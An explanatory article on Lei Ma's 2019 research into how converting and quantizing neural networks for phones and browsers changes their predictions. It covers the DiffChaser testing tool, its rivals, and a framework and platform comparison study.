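# Lei Ma on faults introduced at deployment: DiffChaser and the 2019 study of deep learning frameworks and platforms

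## How a trained network changes before it reaches the user

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers a computer has worked out from examples, not on rules a programmer wrote. Engineers usually train a network on a powerful server and then alter it before anyone uses it. They translate it into another software format, shrink it to fit on a phone, or both. The altered copy can give different answers from the network they tested.

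Lei Ma, a software engineering researcher, co-authored two papers on this problem. *DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) presented a tool that searches for inputs on which a network and its compressed copy give different predictions. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared networks across several training frameworks, and then across phones and web browsers.

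### From the training server to the phone

Take a classifier that reads handwritten digits. LeNet-5, a small network that appears in both papers, takes a grey-scale image and assigns it to one of ten classes, 0 to 9. Most of the work inside is repetitive arithmetic: each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers, the weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. The last layer produces ten raw scores, one for each class. These are the logits. A formula with the name softmax turns the logits $l_0, \dots, l_9$ into probabilities,

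$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}},$$

and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the largest logit already settles the matter.

Training sets a network's weights. The developer trains the network in a framework, the software used to define, train and run it. Guo and colleagues compared four frameworks: Google's TensorFlow, Facebook's PyTorch, Microsoft's CNTK and Apache's MXNet. The developer then measures accuracy on test images not used in training. The measured accuracy applies to the original model running on the server.

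The platform is the PC, server, phone, tablet or web browser where the network runs. In 2019, a developer would convert the digit reader's TensorFlow file to TensorFlow Lite for an Android phone, Core ML for an iPhone, or TensorFlow.js for a browser. Guo and colleagues call the move to another platform "migration".

Converting a network to another framework keeps its weights at 32 bits, but its outputs can still change slightly. The new framework uses its own code for each operation, often on a different processor, and may do the arithmetic in a different order, which affects rounding. Suppose a machine keeps only four significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1000 and then adds another 0.4, it gets 1000, because it rounds down after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 1001. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so the real discrepancies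 are far smaller, but they can accumulate over the many additions a network performs between the image and the logits.

Models still reach phones in much the same way today. Google's *Build once, run everywhere* describes three steps for LiteRT, the successor to TensorFlow Lite: converting a model from PyTorch, JAX or TensorFlow, quantizing it, and deploying it. Google's *Post-training quantization* recommends first converting the model without quantization, partly to give the developer a full-precision baseline for tracing errors that quantization adds later.

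### Eight bits instead of thirty-two

Quantization means storing the weights with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes the file about four times smaller, and Google says it makes the network two to three times faster, or more, on an ordinary processor. When Guo and colleagues ran their experiments, both of TensorFlow's options mapped weights to 8-bit integers on a linear scale, while Core ML let the developer choose 16, 8 or 4 bits and several kinds of mapping.

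The linear mapping is simple enough to do by hand. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* gives it as

$$\text{real value} = (\text{integer} - \text{zero point}) \times \text{scale}.$$

For weights, the zero point is 0 and the integers run from −127 to 127, so only the scale has to be chosen. If the largest of four made-up weights has an absolute value of 1.27, the scale is 1.27 divided by 127, or 0.01. The converter divides each weight by 0.01 and rounds to the nearest integer, and the phone multiplies that integer by 0.01 to get a weight back.

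| Original weight | Divided by 0.01 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8234 | 82.34 | 82 | 0.82 | −0.0034 |
| −0.3761 | −37.61 | −38 | −0.38 | −0.0039 |
| 0.0042 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | −0.0042 |
| −1.2700 | −127 | −127 | −1.27 | 0 |

No error can exceed half the scale, here 0.005, but the smallest weight has been rounded to zero. If the four incoming numbers are all 1, the original weights give a sum of −0.8185 and the restored ones give −0.83. The errors in this example all have the same sign, so they add up. With thousands of weights, many of the errors cancel, but rarely all of them.

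A single large weight can greatly increase the rounding error for the other weights in its group. If the group had contained a weight of 12.7, the scale would have been 0.1, and 0.8234 would have been rounded to 0.8, an error about seven times as large. LiteRT therefore allows a separate scale for each slice of a layer's weights, which Google says greatly improves accuracy.

Many quantized networks also round the activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. Their range is often lopsided, and their zero point can move. Google's specification gives no hard guarantee of identical numbers on every device, and it allows for hardware whose implementation is not "bit-exact". The same quantized file may therefore produce slightly different logits on two phones.

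A developer can reduce the damage from rounding by simulating the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it, which is called quantization-aware training. Post-training quantization skips that step, and Google tells developers who use it to check the accuracy of the result.

Pruning also shrinks a network, by removing weights that contribute little. *Deep Compression for PyTorch Model Deployment on Microcontrollers* (2021) describes pruning LeNet-5 from 61,470 weights to 4,967, with a tolerated accuracy loss of 1%, and then retraining the remaining weights. Pruning reduced the file from about 245 kilobytes to about 25, including an extra byte per weight, and 8-bit quantization reduced it to about 10. Quantization also removed another 76 weights by rounding them to zero, like the third weight in the table. The experiments in the two 2019 papers cover conversion and quantization,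 but not pruning.

### Margins and decision boundaries

A small numerical error is more likely to affect the user when the network's highest scores are close. Suppose the digit reader gives an untidy image a logit of 4.12 for "9" and 4.09 for "4", with every other class far behind. The margin, the gap between the two highest scores, is 0.03, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities of roughly 51% and 49%. If the quantized variant lowers the first logit by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02, the scores become 4.10 and 4.11, and the label changes from 9 to 4. On a neatly written 9, with logits of 8.6 and 2.1, the same shift has no visible effect.

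If no logit changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the gap between any two logits can shrink by at most $2\varepsilon$, so an image with a margin above $2\varepsilon$ keeps its label.

Geometrically, every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The decision boundary is the set of points where the classifier's label switches from one class to another, and the margin there is zero. Quantization moves the boundary slightly. An image between the old boundary and the new one is a disagreement, meaning that the original model and the variant label it differently. When the two boundaries nearly coincide, disagreements lie close to them, and *DiffChaser* is based on this idea.

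This reasoning assumes that the shifts are small. A bug in a converter, such as a wrongly translated operation, could move the logits far enough to change the labels of even images with wide margins. A disagreement on such an image is therefore a reason to suspect something other than rounding.

Test accuracy is a poor way to detect these changes. For example, the original model might classify 9,900 of 10,000 test images correctly. If the variant gets 30 of those wrong but correctly classifies 30 that the original got wrong, accuracy stays at 99% even though 60 images have changed from right to wrong or back. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) therefore reports both the difference in accuracy and the difference in predicted labels for each pair of models.

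### Differential testing

Counting changed labels is also practical because the developer doesn't need to know the correct ones. If the model labels an image 9 on the server and 4 on the phone, the developer knows that the two versions disagree, whichever digit the writer meant. Software engineers call this method differential testing. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) described it from experience at the computer maker Digital with C compilers, the programs that translate C code into machine instructions.

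A tester usually needs an oracle, a source of correct results, but none exists for millions of randomly generated programs. McKeeman instead gave the same program to several compilers and compared their results. A person has to look only when one result differs from the others, which may be due to a bug. This uses computer time to save human effort. In the generated tests, one compiler could not handle a hexadecimal number with too many leading zeros, and another crashed on the constant 1E1000.

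A difference in output suggests a fault but does not prove one. The C standard leaves some choices to compiler writers, so two correct compilers can behave differently. McKeeman also wanted to ignore rounding differences, so the test programs printed only a few significant digits. With a quantized network, however, the effects of rounding are what is being tested. Comparing labels instead of logits has a similar effect to printing fewer digits, because it hides numerical noise unless the noise changes a label.

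McKeeman wrote that developers typically answered a bug report built on a random program with "Nobody would do that," and he granted that such complaints had a substantial basis. Anyone who receives a digit image with artificial noise in it could object in the same way, and the reply should address what real users photograph. Agreement between a compressed copy and the original doesn't show that either is right, because the copy inherits most of the original's mistakes. When the two disagree, the copy's label is sometimes the correct one.

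Researchers had applied differential testing to neural networks before Ma's 2019 papers. *DiffChaser* cites DeepXplore, a 2017 tool, as earlier work that looked for inconsistent behaviour among several networks.

### Lei Ma's part

*Secure Deep Learning Engineering* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, October 2018) reviewed 223 works on the quality, security and interpretation of deep learning and proposed a life cycle for building deep learning software. In that life cycle, deployment comes after testing. A network that has passed its tests goes through "platform calibration" (compression, quantization or a change of framework) and then needs testing again on the device.

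Ma and colleagues saw two difficulties at this stage. The first is that phones and similar devices have limited computing power, so developers must compress or quantize the network, "which could introduce defects". The second is compatibility between frameworks and platforms. For example, Android and iOS did not support TensorFlow directly, so the network had to change format even if it did not need to be smaller. Quantization deliberately reduces precision, so the developer has to decide how much change is tolerable. A changed answer is harder to excuse after conversion, which is not meant to sacrifice anything. Ma and colleagues were also concerned that differences between platforms and frameworks would give attackers openings. They presented these problems as an agenda for research and reported no measurements of how often deployment changes a network's answers.

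In the tool paper *DeepHunter*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) altered images automatically to find errors in networks, including cases where a quantized version fails. They objected to the usual reliance on test accuracy because a weak test set measures only part of a network's quality and can miss defects from quantization or migration.

Those 2018 papers list Ma at the Harbin Institute of Technology, and *Secure Deep Learning Engineering* also lists Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. According to a University of Tokyo profile, Ma became an assistant professor at Kyushu University in Japan in January 2019, moved to the University of Alberta in April 2021, and joined Tokyo's computer science department in April 2023 while keeping a part-time appointment in Alberta. The University of Tokyo lists Ma as an associate professor working on intelligent software engineering and machine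 learning systems, and the University of Alberta's page *Lei Ma* gives the same rank in electrical and computer engineering.

Both 2019 papers list the Kyushu affiliation. *DiffChaser* appeared in August at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Xiaofei Xie is its first author and Ma its second, and Ma and Haijun Wang are the corresponding authors. The empirical study appeared in November at the IEEE/ACM International Conference on Automated Software Engineering (ASE) in San Diego, with Qianyu Guo as first author and Ma as fourth. Guo was also first author of its forerunner, *An Orchestrated Empirical Study on Deep Learning Frameworks and Platforms* (2018), which compared TensorFlow, Theano and Torch on two image datasets and found compatibility problems that grew worse across platforms.

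Xie, Ma, Yang Liu and Xiaohong Li co-wrote both 2019 papers, so agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than a replication by outsiders would be.

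## A search for inputs on which a network and its compressed copy disagree

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* that an 8-bit copy of LeNet-5 labeled only 5 of the 10,000 images in the standard digit test set differently from the original. A developer needs more examples than that to study how the two models differ. DiffChaser produces them by altering test images until the models give different labels.

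The search starts from a seed input $x$, which the original model $f_1$ and the variant $f_2$ both label $y$. The goal is a nearby image $x_D$ that only one of them still labels $y$. In the notation of *DiffChaser*,

$$(f_1(x_D) \neq y \wedge f_2(x_D) = y) \vee (f_2(x_D) \neq y \wedge f_1(x_D) = y).$$

Read strictly, this excludes images to which the two models give different labels, neither of which is $y$. A targeted disagreement is narrower, because one model must still output $y$ while the other outputs a label $t$ that the tester chose in advance, such as 4 for an image of a 9. In both cases, $x_D$ must lie within a distance $d$ of the seed. DiffChaser measures distance as the largest change to any single pixel, so $d$ limits how much each pixel's value may change.

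### Steering towards the boundary

DiffChaser has no direct way to aim at the thin strip between the two models' decision boundaries, where they disagree. It aims at a boundary instead, by looking for images to which a network gives two labels almost equal probabilities. The paper calls a network $c$-uncertain about an image labelled $y$ if some other label $y'$ satisfies

$$|P_f(x, y') - P_f(x, y)| < c.$$

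With $c = 0.2$, an image qualifies if the network gives "9" 55% and "4" 42%, but not if it gives them 60% and 30%. Lowering $c$ restricts the search to images closer to the boundary, until one lands in the strip. In practice, the program minimizes the gap between the two percentages.

It does so with a genetic algorithm, a method that repeatedly combines the best candidates so far and adds random changes:

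1. Make 1,000 copies of the seed and add random noise to each, moving no pixel by more than $d$.
2. Run the copies through the models. If the models disagree on any copy, return it and stop. Otherwise give each copy a fitness value, where lower is better.
3. Keep the best copy. For every other place in the population, choose two parents by tournament, which means drawing a few copies and taking the fittest of them.
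4. Mix the parents' pixels at random to make a new image, then change some of its pixels, at a preset rate, to random values from 0 to 255.
5. Return to step 2, unless the time or the number of rounds has run out.

If the tester can read class scores from both models, the search moves half of the population toward each model's boundary. If the variant's scores aren't available on the phone, the search moves the whole population toward the original model's boundary. The paper describes the method as black-box because the tester never needs either model's weights.

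The fitness value comes from the logits. Write them in descending order as $T_0, T_1, \dots, T_{n-1}$, and write $l_t$ for the logit of a target class $t$. DiffChaser offers three formulas:

$$\text{basic: } |T_0 - T_1| \qquad k\text{-uncertainty: } |T_0 - T_k| \qquad \text{targeted: } |T_0 - l_t|$$

Basic fitness is just the margin. The $k$-uncertainty version looks for places where $k+1$ classes have similar scores, and the targeted version pulls the image towards one chosen class. Here are two candidates with made-up logits, all other classes being far behind:

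| Candidate | Logit for 9 | Logit for 4 | Logit for 7 | Basic fitness | 2-uncertainty fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| B | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Basic fitness ranks A higher, since A is almost on the boundary between 9 and 4. The 2-uncertainty fitness ranks B higher, since three digits are plausible for it. A search for an image that one model classifies as a 7 would also rank B higher.

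The DiffChaser team tried every $k$ from 1 to 9 on 50 seeds per network. On the two LeNets, the search usually found its first disagreement soonest with basic fitness. It also found more than twice as many disagreements as with any other setting, though they were less varied. On the larger ResNet-20, the choice of setting made little difference.

### Against DeepXplore and TensorFuzz

For the main comparison, the team used LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 on handwritten digits and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They made the variants by converting 1%, 50% or all of a network's weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers, a mild change because a 16-bit number still holds about three significant digits. Each tool had 120 seconds for each of 100 seeds, and DiffChaser used basic fitness.

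| Network | Weights cut to 16 bits | DiffChaser | DeepXplore | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 1% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| LeNet-1 | 50% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| LeNet-1 | 100% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 | 1% | 95% | 6% | 0% |
| LeNet-5 | 50% | 100% | 4% | 1% |
| LeNet-5 | 100% | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| ResNet-20 | 1% | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| ResNet-20 | 50% | 100% | 7% | 35% |
| ResNet-20 | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |

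The percentages are the shares of seeds for which each tool found at least one disagreement. DiffChaser was also faster where the other tools succeeded. On the fully truncated ResNet-20, it took about 26 seconds per success, compared with about 57 for TensorFuzz and nearly 100 for DeepXplore.

DeepXplore uses the networks' weights to find changes to an image that would lower one network's confidence in the current label while keeping the other's high. Its designers tested it on separately trained networks with different architectures. When the two networks are an original and its compressed copy, a change that lowers one's confidence lowers the other's almost equally. The two aims therefore nearly cancel, which may explain DeepXplore's poor results.

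TensorFuzz is a harder case because its own developers had reported far better results. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adapted coverage-guided fuzzing, a technique from ordinary software testing. The program adds noise to an image and keeps the result for further changes if it produces internal values in the network unlike any recorded before. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier at 32 bits, cut it to 16 and found no disagreements between the two versions on the 10,000 test images. The fuzzer then found a nearby input on which the versions disagreed for 70% of the images they tried, while random changes found none in the same number of attempts.

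That 70% is far above the 0–2% that TensorFuzz achieved on the fully truncated LeNets. But Odena and Goodfellow tested a different network and truncated activations as well as weights, which creates more numerical error to find. The DiffChaser team followed the published configuration but had to modify TensorFuzz to run on models from Keras, another software library. The low figures are therefore weak evidence about TensorFuzz in general. DiffChaser still did much better on these variants, and even 70% would fall short of its result.

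### TensorFlow Lite and Core ML

The team also converted the three networks with the tools developers used for phones, and again searched from 100 seeds but allowed 180 seconds for each. They ran the Core ML models on a MacBook Pro rather than an iPhone.

| Network | TensorFlow Lite, converted only | TensorFlow Lite, 8-bit | Core ML, converted only | Core ML, 16-bit | Core ML, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
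| LeNet-1 | 15% | 98% | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| LeNet-5 | 18% | 99% | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| ResNet-20 | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The team was surprised to find any disagreements after conversion alone. The paper's text gives the TensorFlow Lite range as 4% to 15%, but its table lists 18% for LeNet-5. On TensorFlow Lite, conversion alone has a small effect and quantization has a large one, as one would expect.

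With Core ML, by contrast, conversion alone yields disagreements for 85–100% of seeds, and storing the weights in 16 bits produces no visible increase. Search times fit this pattern. On ResNet-20, where every Core ML search succeeded, DiffChaser needed about 36 seconds per seed after conversion alone, 34 after 16-bit quantization and 23 after 8-bit. The main cause is therefore probably something the converted and 16-bit copies share, perhaps a flaw in the translation, Core ML's own code for each operation, or the switch from a Linux server to a MacBook. *DiffChaser* suggests implementation issues or platform differences such as floating-point precision, but the experiment can't separate these causes. Comparing the converted copy with the 16-bit copy on the same MacBook would have isolated the effect of the 16-bit weights.

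DiffChaser could also find targeted disagreements. The team took one seed from each of ten classes and searched for a disagreement towards each of the nine other labels, with up to 300 rounds per search. DiffChaser succeeded in 77 of 90 cases on LeNet-5, needing 76 rounds on average, and in all 90 on ResNet-20, needing about 7. The team's explanation is that quantization tends to change larger networks more. The evidence for this is weak, because the team used only ten seeds per network and compared only one large network with one small one.

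### What a success rate of 100% means

A success rate of 100% means that, near each of 100 test images, the program could construct at least one image on which the models disagree, even if they rarely disagree on ordinary test images. Tian and colleagues counted disagreements in the original test sets for the DiffChaser team's own 8-bit TensorFlow Lite models. Out of 10,000 images, they found 9 for LeNet-1, 5 for LeNet-5 and 62 for ResNet-20. DiffChaser's success rates on 8-bit TensorFlow Lite versions of these networks were 98%, 99% and 100%.

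It is also unclear how close "near" is, because the paper gives no value for $d$. This limit applies to the noisy copies in the first step, but the mutation step can set a pixel to anything from 0 to 255, and the published algorithm doesn't check the distance afterward. Turning one black pixel white would exceed any useful limit on single-pixel changes. Some of the images may therefore differ considerably from their seeds.

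This matters because a developer learns very little from a disagreement on an unreadable image. Odena and Goodfellow limited every altered image to a stated distance from its seed, because nearly all images that close to a real digit are still recognisable. In *DiffGAN* (2024), Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues had three people judge whether generated images were valid and went with the majority. *DiffChaser* reports no human check. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also object that tools such as DiffChaser can only produce variations on images the tester already has. Their own tool instead searches among the outputs of an image-generating network, though they tested it on pairs of separately developed classifiers, not on compressed copies.

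### DFLARE's objection

Tian and colleagues made the sharpest criticism of the method in a 2023 journal paper. DiffChaser's fitness function evaluates one model at a time. It rewards an image for being near a boundary but doesn't measure how much the two models differ on it, and an image can be very close to both boundaries without falling between them.

Their alternative, DFLARE, works on a single image. In each round it applies one alteration, such as noise or blurring, and keeps the result if it scores at least as well as the best image so far on

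$$H(x) = \frac{|p_f(x) - p_g(x)|}{0.001} + O(x).$$

Here $p_f$ and $p_g$ are the top probabilities that the original and the compressed model assign. $O(x)$ is 1 if the models' outputs are unlike any that the search has already produced, and 0 otherwise. Dividing by 0.001 gives the difference priority, so novelty matters only when two images have almost the same difference.

Tian and colleagues compared the tools on 21 pairs of models, with 500 seeds, 180 seconds per seed and five repetitions. DFLARE succeeded on every seed. DiffChaser succeeded on 99.4% to 99.8% of seeds for its own three 8-bit models and on 74% to 99.9% for the other digit and CIFAR-10 pairs. On three large networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its success rate was 12% to 21%. DiffChaser used about 3,640 queries on average to find a disagreement and DFLARE used 25, where a query means running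 one image through both models.

Much of that gap follows from the population size. DiffChaser makes 1,000 queries, one per candidate, before it combines any two candidates, so 3,640 queries amount to fewer than four rounds. Its successful ImageNet searches took around 160 of the permitted 180 seconds and about two rounds' worth of queries. The time limit may be as much a cause of the low success rate there as the fitness function.

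Tian and colleagues' follow-up test also complicates their objection. They removed DFLARE's novelty term, so that only the difference between the two models guided the search. If DiffChaser's weakness were mainly its failure to measure that difference, this version of DFLARE should have beaten DiffChaser everywhere, but it did not.

| Network and compression | DiffChaser | DFLARE, difference only | Full DFLARE |
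|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, 8-bit | 99.4% | 41.4% | 100% |
| LeNet-5, 8-bit | 99.7% | 39.4% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, 8-bit | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception (ImageNet), quantized | 20.2% | 79.4% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet), quantized | 21.1% | 87.4% | 100% |
| ResNeXt-101 (ImageNet), quantized | 12.0% | 48.2% | 100% |

On the LeNets, steering towards the boundary worked far better than steering towards a larger difference. This is likely because both models are almost certain about a clear digit, so small alterations barely change the difference and give the search little guidance. On ImageNet, steering towards a larger difference worked better, but there DFLARE also benefits from rounds that take very little computation. The objection describes DiffChaser's fitness function fairly, but it is only partly convincing as an explanation of DiffChaser's failures, since the novelty term accounts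 for much of DFLARE's success on small networks.

The number of queries is more informative than the success rate. Tian and colleagues pruned a different layer in each of thirteen copies of a network named VGG-16. Test accuracy was nearly the same for all of them, between 86.24% and 86.37%, but disagreements were much harder to find in copies with a late layer pruned than in copies with an early one pruned. DiffChaser showed the same trend but was slower. In another test, they trained a small add-on network to correct the compressed models' labels, which removed between 15% and 48% of the disagreements in their evaluation sets. DFLARE still succeeded on every seed for the six repaired models they retested, so its success rate stayed at 100%, but it needed 1.5 to 4.5 times as many queries.

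### Do disagreements really have small margins?

DiffChaser's results can't confirm its premise, because the program looks for disagreements only where margins are small. A fair test has to start from inputs chosen without regard to their margins.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers so that a developer can pick the better of two. They quantized eight such models to 4 bits by up to four methods, 30 combinations in all, and checked which choices changed. Their margin $m$ is the gap between the scores of two answers rather than two classes. As with classes, the choice flips when quantization pushes the gap past zero.

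They treat quantization as random noise added to the margin, with a bell-shaped distribution around zero and a typical size $\sigma$. The probability of a flip is then

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. A margin of zero gives a 50% chance of a flip. At one $\sigma$ the chance is about 16%, at two 2.3% and at three 0.1%. Shewale and colleagues measured $\sigma$ from the two sets of scores instead of tuning it to match the flips.

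Between 88.9% and 100% of the flips occurred at margins below $2\sigma$. This result means more when few comparisons have such small margins. For the smallest model under one method, 64% of all comparisons did, so it is not very surprising that 96% of the flips were among them. The largest model under another method is a much better test, because only 471 of its 6,765 comparisons had margins below $2\sigma$, and all 48 flips were among them. Margin is also a good predictor of which comparisons are more likely to flip, as *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* had found for classifiers in 2022. On the study's main benchmark, a flipped comparison had a smaller margin than an unflipped one about 93% of the time.

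The same 471 comparisons lend some support to DFLARE's objection, since nine in ten did not flip. A disagreement is possible where the margin is small, but the search still has to find the few cases where the noise is large enough and in the right direction to cause one.

The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations, typically by 20–45%. It predicted too few for some chatbots that Shewale and colleagues used as judges, which name the better answer instead of scoring each one. For one small judge, the formula predicted that 23.6% of choices would flip, but 37.6% did. Judges also changed their choices at margins of three to five $\sigma$, where the bell curve implies almost no flips. A search that rewards only small margins, as DiffChaser's does, would steer away from such cases.

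## The same weights in another framework or browser

DiffChaser has to search for disagreements because ordinary test images rarely produce them. Guo and colleagues, however, found two cases where the standard test images were enough. When they moved a trained network into other software without changing its weights, its accuracy on those images fell by more than eight points in one case and more than five in the other.

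Both cases come from a ten-month study in two parts. In the first part, the team trained seven networks in each of four frameworks, TensorFlow 1.12, PyTorch 0.4.1, CNTK 2.6 and MXNet 1.4. LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 classify handwritten digits from MNIST, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 classify photographs from CIFAR-10, and TextCNN, LSTM and GRU classify IMDb film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. In the second part, the team moved the networks trained in TensorFlow to Chrome, Firefox and Safari on a MacBook Pro. They also moved the four image networks to three Android and three Apple devices. The LSTM and GRU could not be converted for these devices because of an "unsupported operation" error.

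### Training in four frameworks

A network had the same settings in every framework. LeNet-1, for instance, went through its training images 200 times, in batches of 128. The team trained each network five times per framework and kept the run that did best on validation data, examples that take no part in the training. The kept runs had these accuracies on the test data, in percent:

| Network | TensorFlow | CNTK | PyTorch | MXNet |
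|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 98.90 | 98.89 | 98.88 | 98.96 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.30 | 99.30 | 99.21 | 99.27 |
| ResNet-20 | 82.66 | 82.93 | 83.85 | 84.33 |
| VGG-16 | 84.70 | 82.77 | 86.12 | 86.52 |
| TextCNN | 89.54 | 89.98 | 89.79 | 90.40 |
| LSTM | 90.11 | 90.50 | 90.56 | 89.17 |
| GRU | 90.73 | 90.92 | 91.59 | 89.80 |

Guo and colleagues call these accuracies similar. That is fair for the digit readers but less so for VGG-16, where MXNet leads CNTK by almost four points. This gap is hard to interpret because chance in training makes even runs in the same framework differ, and the best of five runs doesn't show by how much. The similarity is also partly a result of selection, because the team tried several combinations of settings and reported one with which all four frameworks reached comparable training accuracy.

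Running times differed far more. The GRU took 3.5 seconds to classify 10,000 reviews in MXNet, 86 seconds in TensorFlow and 115 seconds in CNTK, and it ran out of memory in PyTorch. The memory failure may have had more to do with the batch size than with the framework. In the group's 2018 preprint, *An Orchestrated Empirical Study on Deep Learning Frameworks and Platforms*, the related framework Torch ran out of memory on 10,000 photographs at once but handled 1,000 easily.

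The team also attacked the image networks, altering pictures slightly in ways meant to make a network mislabel them. They used three kinds of attack on 1,000 images that all the models had classified correctly, and repeated each attack ten times. To compare the frameworks, they rescaled each attack's success rate $S$ on a model to

$$P = \frac{S - \min}{\max - \min},$$

where min and max are the lowest and highest success rates among the four frameworks' versions of the network. They then added up $P$ over the three attacks. A low total means a robust model. CNTK came out best on three of the four networks, with totals of 0.01, 0.00 and 0.02.

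The rescaling behind those totals removes the size of the differences. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40%, 41%, 41.5% and 42% of images in the four frameworks. The rescaled values are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Success rates of 10%, 50%, 70% and 90% give exactly the same values. A total near zero therefore means that a model was the hardest of the four to fool, possibly by a small margin. One of the attacks succeeded every time on every model, so it contributed nothing to the ranking. In the 2018 preprint, TensorFlow, Theano and Torch each came first on at least one network, so there is little evidence that any one framework is generally more robust.

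### ResNet-20 fails twice

Networks trained separately end up with different weights, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of a framework's arithmetic. The team therefore used MMdnn, a Microsoft conversion tool, to convert the TensorFlow models to the other three frameworks while keeping the weights identical. Most of the converted models were as accurate as their originals. The exception was ResNet-20 in CNTK, whose accuracy fell from 82.66% to 74.35%. On 10,000 test images, that means at least 831 predicted labels changed.

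The same network's accuracy also dropped in the browser, to 77.08%. Quantization can't be the reason, because TensorFlow.js didn't offer it. The browser file was 1.1 megabytes, against 2.4 on the PC, but that is enough to store the 273,066 trainable weights the preprint lists for ResNet-20 at the full four bytes each. The team also checked that the structure and weights were the same on both platforms.

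Accuracy was 77.08% in all three browsers, which suggests that the fault lay in something they shared, such as TensorFlow.js or the laptop, rather than in one browser. The other six networks were exactly as accurate in the browsers as on the PC. On 28,000 photographs altered by testing tools, ResNet-20 scored 68.97% on the PC and 61.96% in the browsers, while the other image networks again matched their PC results. The altered images therefore revealed little about this fault that the ordinary test set had not.

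Accuracy aside, browsers ran the larger networks poorly. ResNet-20 took 1.2 seconds to process the test set on the server, 23 seconds in Chrome and 80 seconds in Safari, where it also used more than four gigabytes of memory.

To find out what had gone wrong, the team picked an image that changed its label in each case and printed the output of every layer. The paper reproduces numbers from the start and the end of the network:

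| Case | Output | Original model | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted to CNTK | One value after the first layer | 2.50329142 | 2.50329163 |
| Converted to CNTK | Logit for class 0, airplane | 5.76 | 1.92 |
| Converted to CNTK | Logit for class 8, ship | 4.20 | 4.97 |
| Moved to Chrome | One value after the first layer | −1.47859037 | −1.47859049 |
| Moved to Chrome | Logit for class 7, horse | 8.46 | 2.48 |
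| Moved to Chrome | Logit for class 2, bird | 5.10 | 3.76 |

After the first layer, the two versions' outputs agree to about seven digits, the most that 32-bit numbers allow. By the last layer, they differ enough that the other version classifies the airplane as a ship and the horse as a bird. The original model classified both images correctly by a wide margin, with softmax over all ten logits giving about 77% for "airplane" and about 95% for "horse".

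In both cases, Guo and colleagues reported that the outputs differ slightly at first and that the difference grows with every layer. For CNTK, they concluded that the two frameworks compute differently and that a deep network can amplify the difference until the label changes. They reported the browser case to the TensorFlow.js developers. According to the study's page *Bug Details and Reports*, the developers attributed it to a bug in "the way our WebGL backend handles 1x1 conv2d kernels" and promised a fix in version 1.0.0.

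### The 1×1 convolutions

WebGL is a browser's interface to the graphics processor. It was built for drawing, but TensorFlow.js uses it for arithmetic by storing a network's numbers as if they were pixels. A convolution computes each point of its output from a small patch of its input, typically 3×3 or 5×5 points. A 1×1 convolution uses a single point and only combines the values, called channels, stored there.

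ResNet-20 needs this operation because of its shortcuts. Each block of layers adds its input to its output, which works only if the two have the same shape. Two of the blocks each halve the width and height of the image and double the number of channels. In *cifar10 resnet*, an example program for the Keras library, a 1×1 convolution on the shortcut makes the shapes match.

The preprint's weight counts show whether the other image networks use 1×1 convolutions. The 20-layer version of the Keras example has exactly 273,066 trainable weights, the preprint's figure for ResNet-20. Two 1×1 convolutions contain 2,656 of these weights, so the count matches only if they are included. LeNet-1 has 3,246 weights. Its two layers of 5×5 convolutions, with 4 and 12 channels, have 104 and 1,212 weights, and its final layer has the other 1,930, leaving none for a 1×1 layer. The counts for LeNet-5 and VGG-16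 also match exactly with only 5×5 convolutions in LeNet-5 and only 3×3 convolutions in VGG-16.

ResNet-20 was therefore almost certainly the only one of the four with the operation that TensorFlow.js computed incorrectly, and it was the only one to lose accuracy. The bug also explains why the first layers matched. In the Keras design, seven ordinary convolutions come before the first block with a 1×1 shortcut, so the early outputs should differ only by rounding.

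### Was CNTK's failure only rounding?

The browser case weakens Guo and colleagues' explanation that amplified rounding errors caused the CNTK result. In the browser, a bug in one operation produced the same pattern, with nearly equal numbers at the start and a wrong label at the end. Outputs from the middle layers would distinguish the two explanations, because amplified rounding errors should grow fairly steadily from layer to layer, whereas a faulty operation should cause a sudden jump where it first occurs. Guo and colleagues write that the CNTK outputs diverged gradually, but they give no numbers for the middle layers, and they also say that the browser outputs differed more in deeper layers.

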